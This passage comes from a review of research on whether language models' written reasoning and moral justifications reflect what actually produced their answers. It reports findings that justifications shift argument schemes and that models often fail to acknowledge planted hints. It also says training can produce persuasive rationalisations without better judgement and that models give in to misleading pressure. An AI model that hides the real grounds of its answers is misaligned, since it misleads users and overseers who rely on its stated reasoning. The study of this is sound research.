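Henselmans and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning may include drawbacks and trade-offs that a polished justification leaves out, and these help to show good grounds. Alternatively, the test may favour reasoning, because a model has both texts when it defends its reasoning but only the justification when it defends its justification.

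The researchers reply that the advantage doesn't depend on length. GLM's reasoning was the longest relative to its justification, but it had the smallest advantage on the marks for the whole defence. Claude's reasoning was shorter than its justification and still did better. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the advantage, but a short second text can also help, and the researchers accept that they haven't ruled this out. A fairer comparison would paste comparable extra material into the conversation when a model defends its justification.

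Only six of the nine models showed their full reasoning. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary written by the provider's system, so the result for those two models compares a justification with a summary. The team lists as a limitation that these summaries may misrepresent the original reasoning. If the general result holds, encrypting the reasoning leaves outsiders with only the justification, which is harder to defend, and no way to compare it with the reasoning.

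Each model also used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and Llama did so on 42%. Overall, the share of arguments from consequences doubled from about 8% in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications, while value-based practical reasoning fell from 72% to 67%. A reader who saw only the justifications would therefore overestimate how much consequences mattered in the models' reasoning.

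Some of these changes may be labelling errors. If Claude identifies the scheme correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would give different labels to two texts that use the same scheme about 19% of the time. For the models that changed scheme least often, this could account for nearly all the apparent changes. Random errors wouldn't explain why arguments from consequences became twice as common, so part of the shift is probably real. Having Claude label the same texts twice would help to show how much of it is real.

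Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models switch to whichever scheme is easiest to defend in a short text. Their results offer little support for this, because the common schemes all scored about equally well.

### Defending an answer is not explaining it

A model might produce acceptable moral verdicts by imitating moral language, without using any morally relevant considerations. Henselmans and colleagues expect such a model's argument to collapse when someone questions its particular steps. This mostly didn't happen, so the team considers the strong form of this worry disproved for these dilemmas.

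That conclusion is too strong. A model can produce new reasons when it answers the questions, just as a person who chose by tossing a coin can defend the result well afterwards. The team could test this by assigning verdicts at random and having models defend them. If those defences scored as highly as the ordinary ones, the scores would not be evidence of how a model had reached its verdict. The team notes that the same models failed another test of whether their moral verdicts were coherent, so a model that can defend a verdict may still not keep to it.

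Training a model to argue well doesn't necessarily improve its judgement either. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote eight competing arguments at a time, each from an assigned ethical theory, and training rewarded those that it judged best itself. They then compared the model before and after training:

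| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts where it sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables matched to the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more consistent and gave more direct advice on the ambiguous dilemmas, which came from the same survey that Henselmans and colleagues used. But it still often agreed with both sides when given the same conflict from each side, and it got slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable. Although the experiment covers one small model, with a single training run for each version, it is a clear case of a model's arguments being rated higher without its judgement improving. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their method could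 produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found signs of something similar in untrained answers to moral dilemmas. The models' justifications had almost the same profile of moral maturity across six very different dilemmas. Some models also used mature-sounding principles to defend choices that didn't reflect them.

Researchers have to change the possible causes of an answer to find out what caused it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the relevant information passes from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the information bypasses it. If changing the written reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on that reasoning.

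In the example of the play, suppose the user mentions wanting to stay friends with the author, and the model recommends the lie, citing kindness. A researcher can edit the model's reasoning so that it favours honesty, then let the model finish. If it still recommends the lie, the reasoning probably didn't produce the verdict. The researcher can also delete the user's remark from the prompt. If the verdict changes, the remark influenced it, even if the model never mentioned it. Such omissions are common. According to a review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that relied on a planted hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

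A model's stated reasoning can be useful without recording everything that happens inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires only that the stated steps are causally relevant and that the conclusion depends on them. Reasoning that meets this standard may still reflect outside influence. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* found that in most of the moral cases where models gave in to misleading pressure, the pressure had influenced the reasoning itself, which never reached the right conclusion.

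An argument can also pass a causal test and still be bad. Suppose the model recommends lying to your friend because she is a Pisces, and changes its verdict when the researcher changes her star sign. Its reasoning did produce the answer, but the argument would fail the first critical question, which is whether star signs have anything to do with how people take criticism.
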